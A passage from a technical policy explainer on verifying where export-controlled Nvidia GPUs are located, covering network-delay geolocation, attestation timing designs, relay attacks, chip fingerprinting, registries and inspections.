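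The researchers then used a worldwide network of measuring probes to locate a B200. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 ms, which meant the machine was within 79 km of it. Using 168 probes, they placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 false locations they tried. They got within 270 km for an older V100, whose nearest reliable probe was farther away.

One other probe in the B200 test was discarded because it reported an impossibly fast reply for its registered position. That position was probably wrong, but an attacker who controlled a landmark could deliberately produce the same kind of false evidence.

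These results are good evidence that delays can locate a server's network connection, but weaker evidence that they can locate a GPU. In the B200 test, the probes timed replies from an open network port, which the host's operating system or network equipment normally sends without involving the GPU. A location verifier has to time a reply from the GPU itself, so the measured delay includes the time the GPU takes to compute the reply.

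### How long a GPU takes to sign

There seems to be no public measurement of how long a Hopper or Blackwell GPU takes to produce a report, so it is unclear how much a verifier could learn by timing the report.

If each millisecond of reply time allows for 100 km of distance, a reply slower than 200 ms cannot rule out any place on Earth, because no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart. A GPU would have to sign a report far faster than that for the timing to distinguish neighbouring countries.

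Some CPUs can produce reports quickly enough. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) states that an AMD processor takes about 4.4 ms to produce a report on a confidential VM. The processor handles one request at a time, so when ten requests arrived together, the last took about 44 ms.

If GPUs also queue requests, an owner could keep the GPU busy while the verifier measures its normal response time, then clear the queue before the real check. If the verifier subtracted 44 ms based on that measurement, the owner would gain almost 40 ms, enough to hide about 4,000 km of distance.

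### Three ways to connect the report to the delay

#### Timing the report itself

In the simplest design, the landmark sends the nonce and measures how long the signed report takes to arrive. A computer in Malaysia can't produce the signature of a GPU in China, so the owner has to forward the nonce to China and wait for the reply.

The measured code only has to include the GPU's existing signing routine. Current firmware can therefore support this design, in CC mode on Hopper and in either mode on Blackwell.

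If a GPU takes 50 ms to sign and the verifier doesn't subtract any of that from the round-trip time, the verifier can never show that the GPU is closer than 5,000 km, which is too loose a limit to distinguish Malaysia from China. The verifier could time its own GPUs and subtract slightly less than the fastest signing time, but an owner might find a way to make the GPU sign even faster.

SPDM's optional challenge request might be quicker, because the GPU returns a signature without the full set of measurements. To find out, Nvidia would have to publish timings, or a researcher would have to measure them on an H100.

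#### Attesting once, then timing a faster reply

A verifier can avoid this problem by checking the slow signature separately from the timed reply:

1. The GPU's firmware agrees on a secret location key with the landmark, using an exchange that the driver can't read or alter unnoticed.
2. The GPU includes a hash of that exchange in its attestation report. The verifier checks the report without timing it.
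3. The landmark sends a new random number and starts the clock.
4. The GPU immediately returns a short code that it computes from the number and the location key.

The timed reply is:

**reply = MAC(k, n)**

Here *k* is the location key, *n* is the random number, and MAC is a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that only someone with the key can compute. Computing a MAC normally takes much less time than computing a public-key signature. If it took 0.1 ms and the verifier did not subtract that time, the distance limit would be only 10 km looser.

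The measured firmware would have to create the key, compute the replies, and prevent the key from leaving the GPU or being used for anything else. The key should also disappear at every reset. Otherwise, the owner could attest on Monday with current firmware, roll back to an old release on Tuesday, and keep answering landmarks with Monday's key.

Nvidia has not documented such a feature for Hopper or Blackwell. CC mode's session keys cannot be used for this, because the driver also holds them. The hardware may well support it. According to Gu and colleagues, the GSP has its own encryption hardware, while SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but not encrypt it, so the GSP seems the better place for the new code.

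Avellar and Grunewald's proposed firmware update could implement this design if Nvidia made the attestation report cover the new keys.

#### Combining GPU and CPU attestation

A program on the CPU could also answer the landmark if the CPU's report covers both the program and the kernel driver, which the GPU doesn't measure. The program would run in a confidential VM, hold the location key, and collect the GPU's report.

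This design needs no new GPU firmware, but it works only in CC mode, and the owner has to run an approved disk image. The landmark measures the distance to the CPU, so the verifier needs separate evidence that the GPU is in the same server.

Intel's combined verdict doesn't by itself show that the CPU and GPU are in the same place. It joins evidence collected separately from the two chips, and Intel's documentation allows the GPU to be "local or remote". A CPU in Malaysia and a GPU in China could therefore sign the same nonce and appear together in one token.

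The approved program could create a stronger connection. An Intel CPU's report has a 64-byte field for data from the virtual machine, and the program could fill it with this hash:

**D = H(n ‖ g ‖ r ‖ p)**

Here *n* is the verifier's nonce, *g* is the GPU's identifier, *r* is the GPU's report, and *p* is the public half of the program's location key. The CPU's signature would then cover one particular GPU and the key used to answer the landmark.

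Before computing this hash, the program would have to check the GPU's certificates, which Nvidia's driver does not validate. It would also have to confirm that its encrypted session ends at the same GPU. Even then, the owner might forward the traffic between the CPU and GPU to another site. The program could check for such forwarding by timing the GPU's replies, since messages inside a server take far less time than messages to another country. No published test of this combination on Nvidia GPUs appears to exist.

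| | Timing the report | Attesting once, then timing a reply | Combining GPU and CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What answers the landmark | The GPU's signing code | New GPU firmware | A program in a confidential VM |
| What the reports must cover | Existing GPU firmware | The location key and the code that uses it | GPU firmware, kernel driver and program |
| Available now | Yes, but without published signing times | Not documented | The parts exist, but someone has to connect them |
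| Main weakness | Signing may be too slow | Nvidia has to build it | The owner may compromise the CPU |

The second design is the most promising when the GPU's owner is suspect, because it tightly limits how far away the GPU could be and doesn't require the verifier to trust the CPU. Until Nvidia builds it, a verifier could time full reports to detect whether a GPU has been moved very far, if signing turns out to be fast enough.

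### Why the GPU, CPU and host need to be one machine

If an owner can combine evidence from different machines, every piece can be genuine even though no single machine produced them all. One server can supply a short delay, another a clean CPU report, and the missing GPU its own signature from abroad.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for CPUs. The paper explains that a confidential VM's report certifies what code is running but not where, so an attacker can relay reports or mix evidence from several machines. The proposed method compares two records of the same start-up, one from the CPU and one from a TPM. The cloud company certifies the TPM, so if the two records match and the links between them hold, the VM is running on one of that company's servers.

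The method was built for Intel processors on Google's cloud, and a formal proof shows that it resists relaying even when the host's software is malicious. AMD's reports don't yet contain all the measurements the method needs.

The method relies on the cloud company being a trustworthy third party with a reputation to protect. This could work when an export agency wants to check a company that rents servers from Google. But if the company being checked owns the data centre, it would be certifying its own machines. A server maker could certify the TPM instead, but its certificate would identify the server without showing where it is.

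*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that authenticated satellite signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system, may be harder to fake than ordinary GPS signals. But here too, if the receiver is outside the GPU, the verifier needs evidence that the two are together.

#### Physical attacks on the CPU

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe using physical attacks to compromise Intel's CPU attestation keys, which let them pass off another computer's GPU report as their own. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to prevent attacks that require physical access, according to SecurityWeek.

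A location verifier is exposed because the suspect has physical access to the server. Chuang and colleagues say that services relying on CPU attestation appear to have responded by checking that the hardware is in a secure cloud site. They also suggest accepting only listed CPUs in places known to be secure. This is circular for location verification, because the attestation was meant to help establish where the hardware is. A list of accepted CPUs would help only if someone other than the owner guarded those CPUs.

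If the GPU answers the landmark itself, a stolen CPU key is not enough to fake the reply. The owner would have to extract a key from the GPU or find a serious flaw in its firmware.

### Identifying a chip without its key

All three designs fail if the owner extracts the GPU's key and leaves a copy on a computer near the landmark. Tee and Happel propose a fingerprint test that depends on the GPU's physical structure instead of a stored key. The GPU's cores race to increase a shared counter, and small manufacturing differences affect the order in which they reach it. The verifier sends a seed that changes the race, so the owner can't reuse an old result. The verifier would need to run the test with many secret seeds before the sale and record the results for comparison.

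A test of this method on 24 rented H200s used two seeds, with ten runs for each GPU and seed. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%. Larger tests would have to show whether the method still works with thousands of GPUs, and after transport or temperature changes.

The test takes about 2.9 seconds, which makes it much better at identifying a chip than at locating one. Tee and Happel warn that an owner might speed up the test, for instance by overclocking the GPU. A 1% improvement would save 29 ms, enough to hide 2,900 km of distance.

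*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* claims to close the relay gap with a memory-timing fingerprint, a map of how long each part of the GPU takes to reach different parts of its memory, because a substitute GPU would not reproduce the map. That might help a tenant who runs the test on a cloud company's GPU, but in a location check the suspect owner runs the test himself. The map barely changed during a six-hour test, so he could record it once and have another computer send the copy. Tee and Happel's changing seeds are meant to prevent this. The comparison in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* also used two different GPU models, which are easier to tell apart than two H100s.

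New hardware could make the key harder to extract. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip and a separate secure processor that would handle location checks. Opening the enclosure might destroy the chip. The paper estimates that development would take one to two years, and that mass production and fitting the enclosures to existing chips would take another year.

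Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that such hardware should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, because absolute protection is the wrong standard. Someone would then have to inspect the enclosures for signs of tampering.

### Registries, repeated checks and inspections

To counter attacks on delay checks, Avellar and Grunewald propose registering each chip at a specific location and putting many landmarks near countries where diversion is a risk. Smugglers can copy the serial number on a GPU's label, but a substitute GPU is easy to notice if the registry also records the identifier in the GPU's certificate. The registry could also list the CPU in the same server, since Intel's processors have a unique identifier that software in a confidential VM can read.

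Owners would have to update the registry when they replace parts, but this should be rare. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year.

#### Checking again

A successful check is weak evidence of where the GPU will be next week. IETF's *V-GAP* (2026), a draft proposal for attested location, therefore ties evidence of a machine's location to a particular period. It also includes a way to prove that a machine is inside an approved area without revealing its coordinates, which might reassure owners who don't want to disclose the exact site.

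The verifier has to choose how long each result stays valid. With monthly checks on a known date, an owner could use a GPU in China for most of the month and fly it back for the check. Checks every few hours at unpredictable times would make this impractical and would cost little once the landmarks exist.

Delay checks can't track a chip in a box or a warehouse, so someone could divert it before it connects to a landmark. An exporter could set a deadline for each GPU's first successful check and investigate any GPU that misses it.

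#### Relays during an inspection

A relay can fool even an inspector who visits the site. If the inspector gives a server a nonce, the server could forward it to a GPU abroad and display the signed reply, as in Parno's cuckoo attack. The inspector would see a server in Malaysia and a valid report from GPU 8372, even if the card in the server were a dummy.

An inspector can prevent this by moving the GPU to a trusted computer with no outside connection and requesting the report there. This takes longer than reading a label, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming with cryptographic attestation of a powered-on chip.

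Remote video is cheaper but easier to fake. An auditor can ask staff to show a particular rack or hold up a new code, which makes it harder to use an old recording or an AI-generated feed. The video still doesn't show which chip produced a signature, since the server on camera could be relaying requests to a chip elsewhere.

#### Asking for chips back

Avellar and Grunewald also propose that the US government ask owners to send randomly chosen GPUs to a nearby embassy or trade office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Officials could then test the GPUs on their own equipment. Copying a GPU's key to a cheap computer would not help the owner, because he would have to produce the GPU itself.

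A small sample could detect a large diversion. If an owner has moved 100 of 1,000 GPUs and the government asks for 20 at random, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of them is missing from the site. If the owner has moved only ten, the chance is about 18%.

An owner could still try to fly a requested chip back before the deadline. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using established couriers, partly because this would make it harder to send the chip from an unauthorised place. The government could also lend the owner a replacement while it tests the chip.

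Avellar and Grunewald suggest running delay checks continuously and following up anomalies with video or a visit, because inspections and returns are more expensive than network messages. Some visits should be random, since a successful relay produces no anomaly. They also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's experience in Iraq, where relying heavily on inspections of individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme. A chip registry could similarly miss smuggled GPUs that nobody had registered, so investigators would still need sales records and other evidence from outside the registry.
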